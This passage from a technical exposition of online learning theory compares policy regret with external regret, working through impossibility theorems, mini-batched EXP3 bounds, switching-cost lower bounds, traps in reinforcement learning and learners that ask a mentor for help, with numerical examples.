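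In the spam filter example, the learner can calculate external regret by running the other filter on the emails it received. For Stackelberg regret, it needs to know how each sender would have adjusted the email to the other filter, and it never sees the original. Chen and colleagues infer some of the missing results by assuming a limit on adjustments, which is 0.1 in this example. The original lies within 0.1 of the email received, and any version written for another filter lies within 0.1 of the original, so that version lies within 0.2 of the email received. If the other filter would classify everything within that distance the same way, the learner knows how it would have classified the sender's new version. If the filter's boundary passes closer than that, the learner cannot tell. If senders can in fact adjust an email by 0.3, some of the inferred results will be wrong.

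External regret also suits a learner too small to affect its surroundings. The two regrets are equal in an oblivious environment and close in a nearly oblivious one. Suppose the learner's past actions can never change the reward of any current action by more than ε. Then the comparator's reward in each round differs by at most ε between the two definitions, so the two regrets differ by at most εT over T rounds. For an investor whose past trades shift each day's reward by at most 0.0001, the regrets differ by at most 1 after 10,000 days. In the bait example, ε is 0.4, so the bound allows a gap of 400 over 1,000 rounds. The size that matters is the learner's, not that of the people it serves. A navigation service that chooses routes for a million drivers may greatly influence tomorrow's traffic, even though a single driver does not.

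The strongest reason to keep external regret comes from game theory. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a joint pattern of play, possibly coordinated, in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action while the others carry on as before. Suppose two algorithms play a game against each other for T rounds. Take the pairs of actions they played, each with the frequency with which it occurred, as the joint pattern. Player 1's gain from switching to a fixed action a is then

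(1/T) Σₜ u₁(a, bₜ) − (1/T) Σₜ u₁(aₜ, bₜ),

where u₁ is player 1's reward and bₜ is the other player's action. For the best choice of a, this is player 1's external regret divided by T. If both players have sublinear external regret, neither has more than a vanishing gain from switching, and their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

The objection about reactions doesn't apply here, because the equilibrium concept itself holds the other players fixed. How much the algorithms earned along the way doesn't matter either, since the purpose of the run is to find the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues describe regret minimization as one of the most efficient and scalable ways to compute equilibria. As empirical support, they cite Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's poker programs, including Libratus, which beat top professionals.

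The computation finds an equilibrium of the game played once. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 0.2. Two players who both use tit-for-tat get 0.6 each. They are also in equilibrium in the infinitely repeated game, because the other player's response would leave a player who defected worse off.

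## Why no learner can guarantee low policy regret everywhere

Arora and colleagues prove in the first theorem of their 2012 paper that for any learner there is a reactive environment in which the learner's policy regret grows in proportion to T.

### An environment in which only the first action matters

The proof builds the environment as follows.

1. Let y be the learner's most likely first action, and let p be the probability that the learner starts with it.
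2. In round 1, every action pays 1.
3. From round 2 on, every action pays 0 if the learner started with y. If it started with anything else, every action pays 1.

Repeating any action other than y earns T. The learner earns only 1 if it starts with y and T otherwise, so it earns T − p(T − 1) on average, and its policy regret is p(T − 1). With k actions, p is at least 1/k, so this regret is linear. (Arora and colleagues write pT, which includes a loss in round 1 that does not occur.)

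With two actions, a uniformly random first choice and T = 1,000, the learner's total reward is 1,000 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half, so its expected policy regret is 0.5 × 999 = 499.5. Its external regret is zero in every run, because after any given history all actions give the same reward.

With 100 actions and a uniform first choice, the policy regret is only about 10, but it is much higher in a reversed environment. Let z be the learner's least likely first action, and let every action give a reward of 1 from round 2 on only if the learner started with z. The probability of that start is at most 1/100, so the learner's policy regret is at least 0.99 × 999, or about 989.

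### Why feedback, computation and randomness don't help

Under full-information feedback, the learner sees after round 1 that every action had reward 1. From then on, it sees either reward 1 for every action or reward 0 for every action. Even a complete description of the environment would not help after round 1, because the first action has already fixed all later rewards.

More computation doesn't help because the learner has no data to compute with before its first action. A harmless trial period doesn't help either. Suppose the decisive round is round 500 instead of round 1. The learner then has 499 rounds of data, but every action gave a reward of 1 in all of those rounds. With two actions, it can still do no better than choosing uniformly at random in round 500, which gives a policy regret of 250.

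Random draws usually protect a learner because their results average out over many rounds, but here only the first draw matters. Suppose the learner starts with action 1 with probability p. Its expected policy regret is p(T − 1) in the environment where action 1 is the wrong first choice, and (1 − p)(T − 1) in the environment where action 2 is. These add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is at least (T − 1)/2. Choosing the first action uniformly achieves this bound, so no other way of randomizing has lower worst-case regret across the two environments.

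### A benign environment with a lasting first impression

Policy regret can be high even when the environment isn't tailored to the learner. The theorem uses an environment that makes the learner's most likely first action the ruinous one. But if a fair coin instead decides which of two actions is ruinous, every learner has an expected policy regret of (T − 1)/2.

People can produce the same structure without meaning any harm. Suppose a language-learning app sends each new user a daily reminder, either gentle or brisk. Half of the users like gentle reminders and half like brisk ones. A user who dislikes the first reminder mutes the app permanently. The reward is 0.5 on the first day either way. After that, it is 0.8 a day if the user left the reminders on and 0.3 if not. The users want to learn the language and know nothing about the app's algorithm.

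Over 1,000 days, the right first reminder leads to a total of 799.7 and the wrong one to 300.2. Any algorithm picks the wrong first reminder for half of these users, so its expected policy regret is about 250 per user. Its external regret is zero, since the style of a later reminder makes no difference.

We could also give up the worst-case guarantee and use data about the app's users. If 90% of them like gentle reminders, the app should start with a gentle one, and its expected policy regret falls to about 50 per user. This is a large improvement, but the regret still grows linearly with the number of days. Data from earlier users help only as far as they predict what the next user will like.

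### Limits on memory and on the size of reactions

The theorem's environment has unlimited memory, since the reward in round 1,000 depends on an action taken 999 rounds earlier. If the environment has memory m, the first action can affect only the next m rounds. With a memory of 7, a bad first action loses at most 7 units of reward, however long the game lasts. The learner can therefore achieve sublinear policy regret by mini-batching if the memory limit is fixed. The limit must stay fixed or grow more slowly than T, because with a memory of T/2, one action can still lower the reward in half of the rounds.

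A learner can still guarantee low policy regret against an environment with unlimited memory if the environment's reactions are small enough. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) cites the 2012 theorem and avoids it by capping the environment's total reaction. Let εₜ be the most by which a different history could change any action's expected reward in round t. The paper assumes that over any n consecutive rounds, the εₜ add up to at most a constant times √n. Policy regret and external regret then differ by at most order √T, so a learner with sublinear external regret also has sublinear policy regret. The theorem's environment violates this assumption because εₜ is 1 in every round after the first, which adds up to 999 over 1,000 rounds.

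A third possibility is to allow large, long-lasting reactions but require that the learner can undo them. Then no first move can do permanent harm, but some algorithms can still have high policy regret.

### An environment that copies EXP3

EXP3 calculates its probabilities from its past actions and rewards by a fixed formula, so an environment that knows those actions and rewards can calculate the probabilities too. In Arora and colleagues' second construction, the environment sets each action's reward to 1 minus the probability that EXP3 will take it next. Arora and colleagues assert without a full proof that EXP3 then has linear policy regret. We can check this directly in the two-action case for the version of EXP3 that estimates losses.

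If EXP3 takes the two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p in a given round, its expected loss in that round is p² + (1 − p)². This is at least 1/2 for any p, so its expected total loss over 1,000 rounds is at least 500.

If a comparator always plays action 1, the environment applies EXP3's formula to that history instead. The loss of action 1 is p, and EXP3 estimates a loss by dividing it by the action's probability, so the estimate is p/p = 1. The weight of action 1 is therefore multiplied by exp(−η) in every round, so its copied probability falls towards 0 and its reward rises towards 1. With the usual learning rate for 1,000 rounds, about 0.026, the comparator loses about 27 in total and earns 973, so EXP3's policy regret is at least 473. For larger T, the comparator's loss grows in proportion to √T, while EXP3's grows in proportion to T.

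EXP3 never settles on one action. Whichever action it takes has an estimated loss of 1, so the two weights fall at about the same rate and the probabilities stay close to 1/2. Both actions then have about the same total loss on EXP3's own history, and its external pseudo-regret is only about 3.

The learner can recover from any action in this environment. If it abandoned EXP3 after 500 rounds and repeated one action, that action's reward would climb towards 1, and the learner would again lose about 27 points along the way. EXP3's policy regret comes from losing about half a point in nearly every round, and a learner that repeats either action from the start avoids this regret completely. The construction therefore shows that a standard algorithm can have linear policy regret in an environment where high reward is easy to earn, but not that every learner must.

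The result depends on the version of EXP3. The original version estimates rewards, so repeating an action raises its copied probability and lowers its reward. A comparator that always plays the same action therefore does badly too.

### Which reactive environments can a learner learn?

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, had already studied which environments let a learner reach the best long-run average reward, without limiting the environment's memory. An environment is *recoverable* if the best long-run average is still achievable after any finite sequence of actions. The theorem's environment isn't recoverable, because the best achievable average falls from 1 to 0 if the learner's first action is y.

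For any countable list of recoverable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct a learner whose running average repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to the best value, but may also repeatedly drop far below it. To keep the average high, they also require recovery to be fast. An environment is *value-stable* if a learner that makes k arbitrary moves and then finds out how the environment works can always catch up with one that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k.

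An adaptation of one of their examples shows why speed matters. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B always gives 0 in one environment. In the others, B starts to give 1 once the learner has taken A at least s times and has taken B more times in a row than it has taken A in total. The learner doesn't know s, or whether B ever gives a reward. After 500 rounds of A, it needs 501 consecutive rounds of B to test whether the reward appears. If B still gives 0, the learner's average reward has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.25, and s may be larger than 500. If the learner keeps testing, its average will keep falling to about 0.25, but if it stops, it will miss the reward of 1 in some other environment. No learner can therefore reach the best average in every environment, even though a learner that knew its environment could recover from any mistake.

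Ryabko and Hutter prove that, for any countable list of value-stable environments, a single learner can reach the best average reward in every one. The learner acts as if the first environment on its list were the true one, but occasionally tests another in which it could earn a higher average. It crosses an environment off the list when the rewards contradict it. Because the learner can recover quickly, the reward lost to these tests is small relative to the time elapsed. The learner's average approaches the best that any strategy could achieve, so its policy regret is sublinear.

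The theorem gives no rate at which the regret shrinks. Arora and colleagues describe the algorithm as intractable, and they think their own limit on memory serves the same purpose as rapid recovery. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) call the condition on the environments restrictive.

### Traps in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a trap is a state, or group of states, with low rewards that the learner cannot leave. Suppose a cleaning robot works on an upper floor. It gets a reward of 0.6 per round in the hall and 0.7 beside the stairs. In each round beside the stairs, it has a 1% chance of falling, after which it gets no reward for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 rounds, always cleaning the hall yields a total reward of 600, and always cleaning beside the stairs yields about 70 on average. Always cleaning beside the stairs has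 zero external regret, because the reward there is higher until the robot falls and zero everywhere afterwards, but its policy regret is about 530.

A robot that doesn't know about the stairs might try that area for 100 rounds to see how well it pays. It has a 63% chance of falling during those rounds. If it doesn't fall, all its data will make the area look like the better choice.

Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes such cases by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) object in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that algorithms built on this assumption disregard catastrophic failure.

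In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) measure regret against strategies run from the start, as policy regret does, and allow every strategy as a comparator. They note that traps make this regret linear in general, so they assume a form of recoverability, meaning that the best achievable discounted future reward after many rounds of the worst behaviour must be nearly as high as after many rounds of optimal behaviour. Under this assumption and some conditions on the discounting, they prove sublinear regret for Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a possible environment from the current posterior distribution and follows the best strategy for that environment for a while.

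We could instead lower the standard. A learner is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from wherever it has ended up. Like external regret, this standard takes the learner's actual history as given. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that a learner that destroys itself in the first round meets the standard, because it can earn nothing afterwards.

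Lowering the standard this way also encourages dangerous exploration. A learner that must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment has to keep trying everything, because any neglected course of action might lead to something better. Cohen and colleagues consider learners that meet the strong form of this standard in an environment where no strategy can earn close to the maximum reward forever. They prove that any given event will then, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the learner. Such a learner will therefore either destroy itself or become too incapacitated to do so.

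### Asking for help

The 2012 theorem also assumes that the learner gets no warning before it acts. A mentor who knows which first action is ruinous would remove the problem by answering one question. In larger environments, the learner needs to know when to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that sees a new situation in each round and may ask a mentor what to do. It shows that if the learner asks in a vanishing share of rounds, it can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

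The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so learning the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times. If one in 40,000 wrong actions causes a catastrophe on average, the learner has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting through all the rounds without one.

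A positive result therefore needs further assumptions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, allow states that the learner can never leave and never reset the learner to its starting state. They compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, passing through the mentor's own states. This is policy regret with the mentor as the comparator. They prove that both the regret and the number of questions are sublinear under these assumptions:

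- The mentor is available in every round and, when asked, shows what it would do in the current state before the learner acts.
- Knowledge carries over between similar states. If the learner uses the mentor's action from another state, the probabilities of what happens next change by at most a constant times the distance between the two states.
- The learner knows a class of strategies that includes the mentor's, and this class is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. For the broader of the two kinds of class that the theorem covers, the next state must also be random enough not to concentrate on a few possibilities.
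- The learner observes the whole state and can measure exactly how far it is from the states in which it has asked before.

The learner asks for help whenever the current state is too far from every state in which the mentor recommended the action the learner is about to take. It doesn't need to know how the environment works or to see any rewards.

If a state consists of n numbers, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, this is about 32,000 for n = 1 and about 534,000 for n = 10, so in the second case the learner may need help in more than half of the rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and that recognizing unfamiliar states reliably is a major open problem. The guarantee also measures regret only against the mentor, so if the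 mentor would clean beside the stairs, a robot that follows it can have no regret and still fall down them.

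## Environments that forget: how low policy regret is achieved and what it costs

A limit on the environment's memory lets a learner recover from any mistake, but standard algorithms can still have linear policy regret. In the bait example, where the memory is 1, EXP3 keeps its external regret low by showing bait in nearly every round, so its policy regret is about 0.3 a round. Arora and colleagues left open whether unmodified EXP3 might have low policy regret when the environment's memory is limited, and the bait example shows that it does not.

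Their own solution is mini-batching, in which the learner repeats each action for long enough to see most of its consequences.

### Mini-batching

Mini-batching works with any algorithm for bandit feedback, such as EXP3, which we can call the base algorithm. It divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds. In each block, the learner does the following:

1. Draw an action from the base algorithm's current probabilities.
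2. Take this action in all τ rounds of the block.
3. Average the τ rewards.
4. Give this average to the base algorithm as if it were the reward from a single round, so that the base algorithm updates its weights once per block.

In the bait example, blocks of two rounds are enough to reverse the ranking of the items. These are the average rewards per round:

| | Block of plain items | Block of bait |
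|---|---|---|
| After a block of plain items | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After a block of bait | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Bait always yields 0.1 more reward than the plain item in a single round but 0.1 less in a block of two, because the first bait item lowers the reward from the second. With blocks, EXP3 moves towards the plain item, and its policy regret falls. Its external regret rises if we still calculate it round by round, since bait would have yielded more in every round in which the learner showed the plain item.

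The habit-forming item needs blocks longer than six rounds to look better than the plain item after a run of plain items, as with de Farias and Megiddo's phases. Shorter blocks help if the learner already shows the habit-forming item often. With blocks of four rounds, its average reward is 0.45 after a plain block and 0.9 after a habit-forming one, so it beats the plain item if more than a third of the blocks are habit-forming. Without blocks, the threshold was 79% of rounds. But with blocks of six rounds or fewer, a learner that has drifted towards the plain item will not come back.

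### The bound and its proof

Suppose the base algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J) in every reactive environment. Theorem 2 of the 2012 paper states that if the environment has memory m and the blocks are longer than m, the policy regret of the mini-batched algorithm is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

To prove this, take any action a as the comparator.

1. *Treat each block as one round of a shorter game.* The reward in this game is the block's average, and the number of rounds, J, is T/τ rounded down. The shorter game is itself a reactive environment, so the base algorithm's external regret in it is at most R(J). Each block contains τ rounds, so in the original units the learner falls at most τR(J) behind the external comparator. This comparator plays a throughout each block, but always starts from the learner's actual history before that block.
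2. *Replace the learner's history with the comparator's own.* From round m + 1 of a block onwards, the last m actions are all a, whichever history came before the block, so the rewards are identical. In the first m rounds they may differ, but by at most 1 each. Changing the history therefore changes the comparator's total by at most m per block, or Tm/τ overall.
3. *Add the remaining rounds.* If τ does not divide T, fewer than τ rounds remain at the end, and the learner loses at most 1 in each.

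Adding the three amounts gives the bound. The first term comes from learning with fewer observations, since the base algorithm gets only T/τ of them and every mistake lasts for τ rounds. The second term covers the periods after a possible switch, when the rewards still depend on the previous block. Only the second step of the proof uses the limit on memory.

Long blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. If R(J) is CJ^q for some constant C, the first term is CT^q τ^(1−q). Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal when

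T^q τ^(1−q) = T/τ, so τ = T^((1−q)/(2−q)).

Both terms are then of order T^(1/(2−q)), and the leftover term τ is smaller. For EXP3, q is 1/2, so blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds turn an external regret of order √T into a policy regret of order T^(2/3). Arora and colleagues also apply the theorem to problems with a continuous range of actions, obtaining policy regret of order T^(3/4) from a base algorithm with q = 2/3 and T^(4/5) from one with q = 3/4.

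The theorem extends to larger comparator classes if the base algorithm has an external regret guarantee against the same class. For comparators with at most s switches, the last term becomes (s + 1)τ, because the switches fall in at most s blocks and add at most τ to the bound in each. For internal and swap regret, the bound keeps its original form.

### Choosing the block length

The block length matters a lot in practice. For EXP3, Arora and colleagues use the bound R(J) = √(7Jk ln k) and recommend a block length of (7k ln k)^(−1/3) T^(1/3). With two actions, a memory of 10 and a million rounds, this length is about 47 rounds. The table compares it with two others.

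| Block length τ | Learning, τR(T/τ) | Memory, Tm/τ | Leftover, τ | Bound on policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 21,400 | 212,800 | 47 | 234,200 |
| 345 | 57,900 | 29,000 | 345 | 87,200 |
| 2,000 | 139,300 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 146,300 |

The recommended block length does not depend on m, so the learner can use it without knowing how long the environment's memory is. However, most of the bound comes from the memory term, and the bound grows in proportion to m + 1. The theorem also requires blocks longer than m. When m is 100, the recommended blocks are long enough only in games of more than about 9.7 million rounds.

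A learner that knows m can balance the terms better. For EXP3, the best block length is about (2m√T/C)^(2/3), where C = √(7k ln k). Here, that length is 345. The bound is then about 1.9(7mk ln k)^(1/3) T^(2/3), so a memory eight times as long only doubles it. The algorithm in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (2025) changes its action rarely instead of using fixed blocks. With parameters set for a known m, memory also adds regret of order (mk ln k)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

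Knowing m also lets the learner leave the first m rewards of each block out of the average. The average then depends only on the current block's action, so the base algorithm faces an oblivious environment and needs a guarantee only for that case. With the habit-forming item, for example, the learner would ignore the first three rewards, and any block longer than three rounds would average 0.9. For rewards that are linear in a continuous action, this change lets Arora and colleagues use a better base algorithm and improve their bound from T^(3/4) to T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

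Even with the best block length, the policy regret guarantee is much weaker than the external regret guarantee. EXP3's external regret bound falls to 0.01 a round after about 97,000 rounds. With a memory of 10, the policy regret bound is 0.087 a round after a million rounds and reaches 0.01 only after about 650 million. These are worst-case guarantees, and a learner may do much better in a particular environment. In 2012 it was also unclear whether a better algorithm could guarantee √T policy regret, since Arora and colleagues had no matching lower bounds.

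### Why the learner has to switch

In 2013, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that no algorithm with bandit feedback can guarantee policy regret of lower order than T^(2/3), even if the environment's only reaction is to subtract 1 from the reward each time the learner switches actions. However, their proof needed rewards outside the usual range.

Their environment has two actions. The reward of action 1 follows a random walk, changing each round by an independent normal draw with standard deviation 1. The reward of action 2 always differs from that of action 1 by a fixed gap ε = T^(−1/3), and a coin toss before the first round decides whether action 2 is better or worse. For T = 1,000,000 rounds, the gap is 0.01.

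If the learner keeps taking the same action, it sees only the random steps, which have the same distribution whichever action is better. If it switches, the change in reward is a random step plus or minus 0.01. Each switch therefore gives one measurement of the gap, with noise 100 times as large as the gap. To identify the better action reliably, the learner needs on the order of 100² = 10,000 measurements and loses 1 for each. If it switches much less often, it can do little better than guess. A wrong guess loses 0.01 a round, or 10,000 in total, so the average loss from guessing is 5,000.

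To make this precise, let S be the expected number of switches, counting the first round as one.

1. The probability of any event, such as the learner taking action 1 in most rounds, differs by at most ε√S between the case where action 1 is better and the case where action 2 is. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how well anyone can distinguish two probability distributions.
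2. At least one action takes up half of the rounds or more. By the first step, the probability that the worse action does so is at least (1 − ε√S)/2, and the learner then loses at least εT/2.
3. Adding the switching costs, the expected regret is at least S − 1 + (εT/4)(1 − ε√S).

For a million rounds this is at least 2,340, whatever S is. In general, it is at least about 0.23 T^(2/3). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use a slightly looser argument and get T^(2/3)/10. The bound holds on average over the random rewards, so every learner has at least this much regret on some fixed sequence of rewards.

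The gap of T^(−1/3) makes the problem hard. The learner needs about 1/ε² switches to detect a gap of ε, which adds about 1/ε² to its regret, while ignoring the gap adds about εT. Both amounts are about T^(2/3) when ε = T^(−1/3). A larger gap would be easier to detect, and a smaller one would add less regret if ignored.

But a random walk does not stay between 0 and 1. After a million steps, it is typically about 1,000 from where it started. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore replace the usual range with two weaker conditions. Within a round, the rewards for any two histories may differ by at most 2. From one round to the next, the reward of a repeated action may drift by at most √(3 ln t + 16), which is about 7.6 in round 1,000,000. Under these conditions, they prove a lower bound of T^(2/3)/40.

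Policy regret can also be held to order T^(2/3) when rewards drift. One algorithm does this by dividing the game into about T^(2/3) epochs. In each epoch, it tests every action by playing a reference action for m + 1 rounds and then the tested action for m + 1 rounds. By the last round of each run, the environment's memory contains only the action being played, and subtracting the reference reward from the tested action's reward removes most of the accumulated drift. Hedge uses these differences to choose the action for the rest of the next epoch. With 10,000 epochs in a million rounds, two actions and a memory of 10, the tests would take up 44 of the 100 rounds in each epoch.

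### A random walk that stays in range

Because the rewards drifted, it remained open whether T^(2/3) was also the right rate for rewards between 0 and 1. Shrinking the walk's steps does not settle this. Steps of 0.001 would keep a million-round walk within a range of about 1, but a gap of 0.01 would then be ten times as large as the noise, and a single switch would reveal the gap.

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, solved the problem with a *multi-scale random walk*. An ordinary random walk adds a random step to the value from the previous round, while the multi-scale walk adds it to the value from a chosen earlier round, called the parent. The parent of round t is found by writing t in binary and changing the last 1 to 0. Round 180 is 10110100 in binary, so its parent is 10110000, or round 176. The parent of 176 is 160, the parent of 160 is 128, and the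 parent of 128 is the starting point. The value in round 180 is therefore the sum of four random steps, compared with 180 in an ordinary walk.

The paper describes such processes by two numbers. The *depth* is the largest number of steps that add up to a single value, and it determines how far the rewards wander. The *width* is the largest number of rounds that any one moment separates from their parents, and it determines how much the learner can find out from one switch. These are the values for a million rounds:

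| Process | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Ordinary random walk | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Multi-scale random walk | at most 20 | at most 20 |

Independent draws stay in range, but the learner could estimate each action's average by repeating it, so it would need very few switches. An ordinary random walk prevents this but drifts too far. The multi-scale walk is a compromise, since both its depth and its width are at most about log₂ T.

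If the learner took the same action in a round and in its parent round, it cannot learn which action is better from the difference between the two rewards. A switch between the two rounds makes the difference informative, but each switch separates at most 20 rounds from their parents, so it can provide at most 20 measurements instead of one. This reduces the number of switches the learner needs by only a logarithmic factor. Dekel and colleagues choose the step size so that all the values stay in range with probability at least 5/6, and clip any that fall outside it.

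For k actions, the resulting lower bound is k^(1/3) T^(2/3)/(100 log₂ T). Mini-batched EXP3 achieves this rate in both T and k, up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm's regret can grow substantially more slowly. If the switching cost is c instead of 1, the bound is proportional to c^(1/3). It also holds, up to constants, if every reward is 0 or 1 before switching costs are subtracted.

The lower bound shows how regret grows with the number of rounds, but its constants are loose. For two actions and a million rounds, it is about 6, while mini-batched EXP3 guarantees a regret of at most about 40,000 with switching costs. The older lower bound of √(Tk)/20, which ignores switching costs, gives 71. The newer bound exceeds the older one only after about 400 trillion rounds.

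Dekel and colleagues also derive a trade-off between regret and switching. If an algorithm guarantees regret of order T^α before switching costs, some sequence of rewards forces it to switch about T^(2(1−α)) times, up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm with the usual √T guarantee may therefore have to switch in nearly a constant share of rounds. Mini-batching reaches the compromise at α = 2/3, where regret and the number of switches are both about T^(2/3). The lower bound also applies to reinforcement learning with bandit feedback and arbitrarily changing rewards, because switching costs are a special case in which the learner's state is its previous action.

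### What full information changes

Under full-information feedback, a learner with switching costs can learn without switching, because it sees the rewards of all the actions while it repeats one. It can achieve regret of order √T with about √T switches.

Hedge switches too often because it draws a new action in every round. The Shrinking Dartboard algorithm keeps Hedge's probabilities but avoids most of the draws. In a simple version, the learner keeps its current action with probability exp(−η × the action's last loss). Otherwise it draws a new action from Hedge's current probabilities. Each action is as likely in each round as it is under Hedge, so the regret before switching costs is the same. The chance of a new draw is at most η per round. With two actions, a million rounds and η = 0.00118, Hedge's regret and the expected number of switches are each at most about 1,180, so the total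 regret is at most about 2,360.

This method would also work for longer memories if the learner could see the comparators' rewards, meaning the reward each action a would give in each round after a history of only a. The learner could then run Shrinking Dartboard on these rewards. Its actual reward would differ from the comparator reward for its chosen action only in the m rounds after each switch, so its policy regret would be at most Hedge's regret plus m times the number of switches. With a memory of 10 and a suitable η, this bound is about 5,400 over a million rounds, compared with 87,200 for mini-batched EXP3.

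Full-information feedback does not show these rewards, and it adds nothing to bandit feedback in the environment of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues where both actions always give the same reward. That environment gives a lower bound of order T^(2/3) for full information and memory 2. They build it by taking their random walk with switching costs and delaying each reward by one round. In round t, both actions give the reward of the action chosen in round t − 1, minus 1 if that choice was a switch. The learner then knows exactly as much as a bandit learner in the original environment. A strategy with lower regret here would also have lower regret under bandit feedback, which the earlier proof rules out. Because this argument reuses the ordinary random walk, it also depends on the assumption of drifting rewards.

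Mini-batching achieves T^(2/3) policy regret in this environment, so the lower bound gives the right rate. The bound also shows that switching as rarely as Shrinking Dartboard does, about √T times, is not enough, because under full information with memory 2 the learner has to switch more often to find out which action is better.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues settled every case except full information with memory 1, where the best rate lay somewhere between √T and T^(2/3). Feng and Loh settled that case in 2018 by proving a lower bound of T^(2/3)/(500 log₂ T). In their environment, the reward in round t is the previous action's value in a multi-scale random walk, minus 1 if the current action differs from the previous one. The learner sees the rewards of both current actions, but these differ only by the known switching cost, so it learns only the value of the action it took in the previous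 round, just as under bandit feedback. The rewards stay in a fixed range, so the T^(2/3) rate for full information no longer requires rewards that drift, for any memory of 1 or more.

Ordinary switching costs also have memory 1, yet they allow √T regret under full information. The difference is that with ordinary switching costs the learner sees what each action is worth in the current round, whereas in Feng and Loh's environment it sees an action's value only after taking that action.

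### The rates for each environment

The table shows the best known upper and lower bounds on policy regret relative to one repeated action. It leaves out logarithmic factors and treats k and m as fixed.

| Environment | Full information, upper | Full information, lower | Bandit, upper | Bandit, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T | √T | √T |
| Switching costs | √T | √T | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
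| Memory 1 | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Memory m | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T | T | T |

In every row, the upper and lower bounds now match. The rate is the same whether the environment remembers one action or a hundred, although the constants differ. The lower bounds come from environments whose rewards change unpredictably over time, so they do not automatically apply to environments with more structure, such as those in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), where the response to the learner's last m policies is fixed.

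Many real learners get feedback somewhere between the two types. For example, a bank that offers one credit card also learns something about similar cards. A *feedback graph* records which other actions' rewards the learner sees when it takes a given action. *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (Arora, Marinov and Mohri, 2019) shows that, with switching costs, the regret rate is T^(2/3) whenever two actions do not reveal each other's rewards. This holds even if a third action reveals both, because that action's reward can be so low that taking it adds as much regret as switching. Near-complete feedback is therefore not enough to reach √T. This result closes a gap that Feng and Loh left for such graphs, at least when the learner always sees its own reward.

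Extra feedback can still reduce the constant. In the 2019 paper, the learner sometimes sees a true comparator reward, which is the reward another action would have given if the learner had been repeating it. The paper's example is a doctor with two similar patients on different treatments, each of whom shows roughly how the other would have fared. If γ actions are enough to reveal all the others, the policy regret is of order (mγ)^(1/3) T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so k matters only through γ. With 100 treatments, four of which together reveal the rest, the factor falls from 100^(1/3), about 4.6, to 4^(1/3), about 1.6.

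Some rates are still uncertain when feedback reveals less than bandit feedback. A learner may be unable to see the reward of the action it takes, like an inspector who approves a product without testing it and so never learns whether it was faulty. If it can see some rewards only by taking particular other actions, the best external regret is of order T^(2/3), and Feng and Loh use mini-batching to turn this into policy regret of order T^(3/4). Their lower bound is of order T^(2/3), and they leave open whether any problem of this kind requires T^(3/4).

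## Other restrictions that make low policy regret achievable

A limit on memory excludes many ordinary environments. For example, a trainee who improves with every task is an environment with unlimited memory, because each result depends on all the practice so far. Arora and colleagues proved that low policy regret is impossible in some environments with unlimited memory, but a learner can still keep policy regret low in others if it knows something about the form of the reactions.

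### Rewards that change with use

*Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (Heidari, Kearns and Roth, 2016) studies environments in which an action's reward depends only on how many times the learner has used that action. In its crowdsourcing examples, workers may get better at an unfamiliar job, such as tracing neurons in brain images, and worse at a tedious one, such as transcribing licence plates.

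One restriction is that an action's reward never falls as the learner repeats it, and each gain is no larger than the one before. The best possible sequence then repeats a single action. That action is hard to identify because it may start with the lowest reward.

Suppose an agency assigns 10,000 tasks, one at a time, to either an experienced worker or a trainee. The experienced worker always scores 0.6. The trainee scores 0.002 on the first task and gains 0.002 with each further task, reaching 0.9 on the 450th and staying there.

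| Learner | Tasks given to the trainee | Total reward | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the experienced worker | 0 | 6,000 | 2,798 |
| Hedge | about 124 | about 5,941 | about 2,857 |
| Algorithm of Heidari and colleagues | 9,695 | 8,706 | 92 |
| Always the trainee | 10,000 | 8,798 | 0 |

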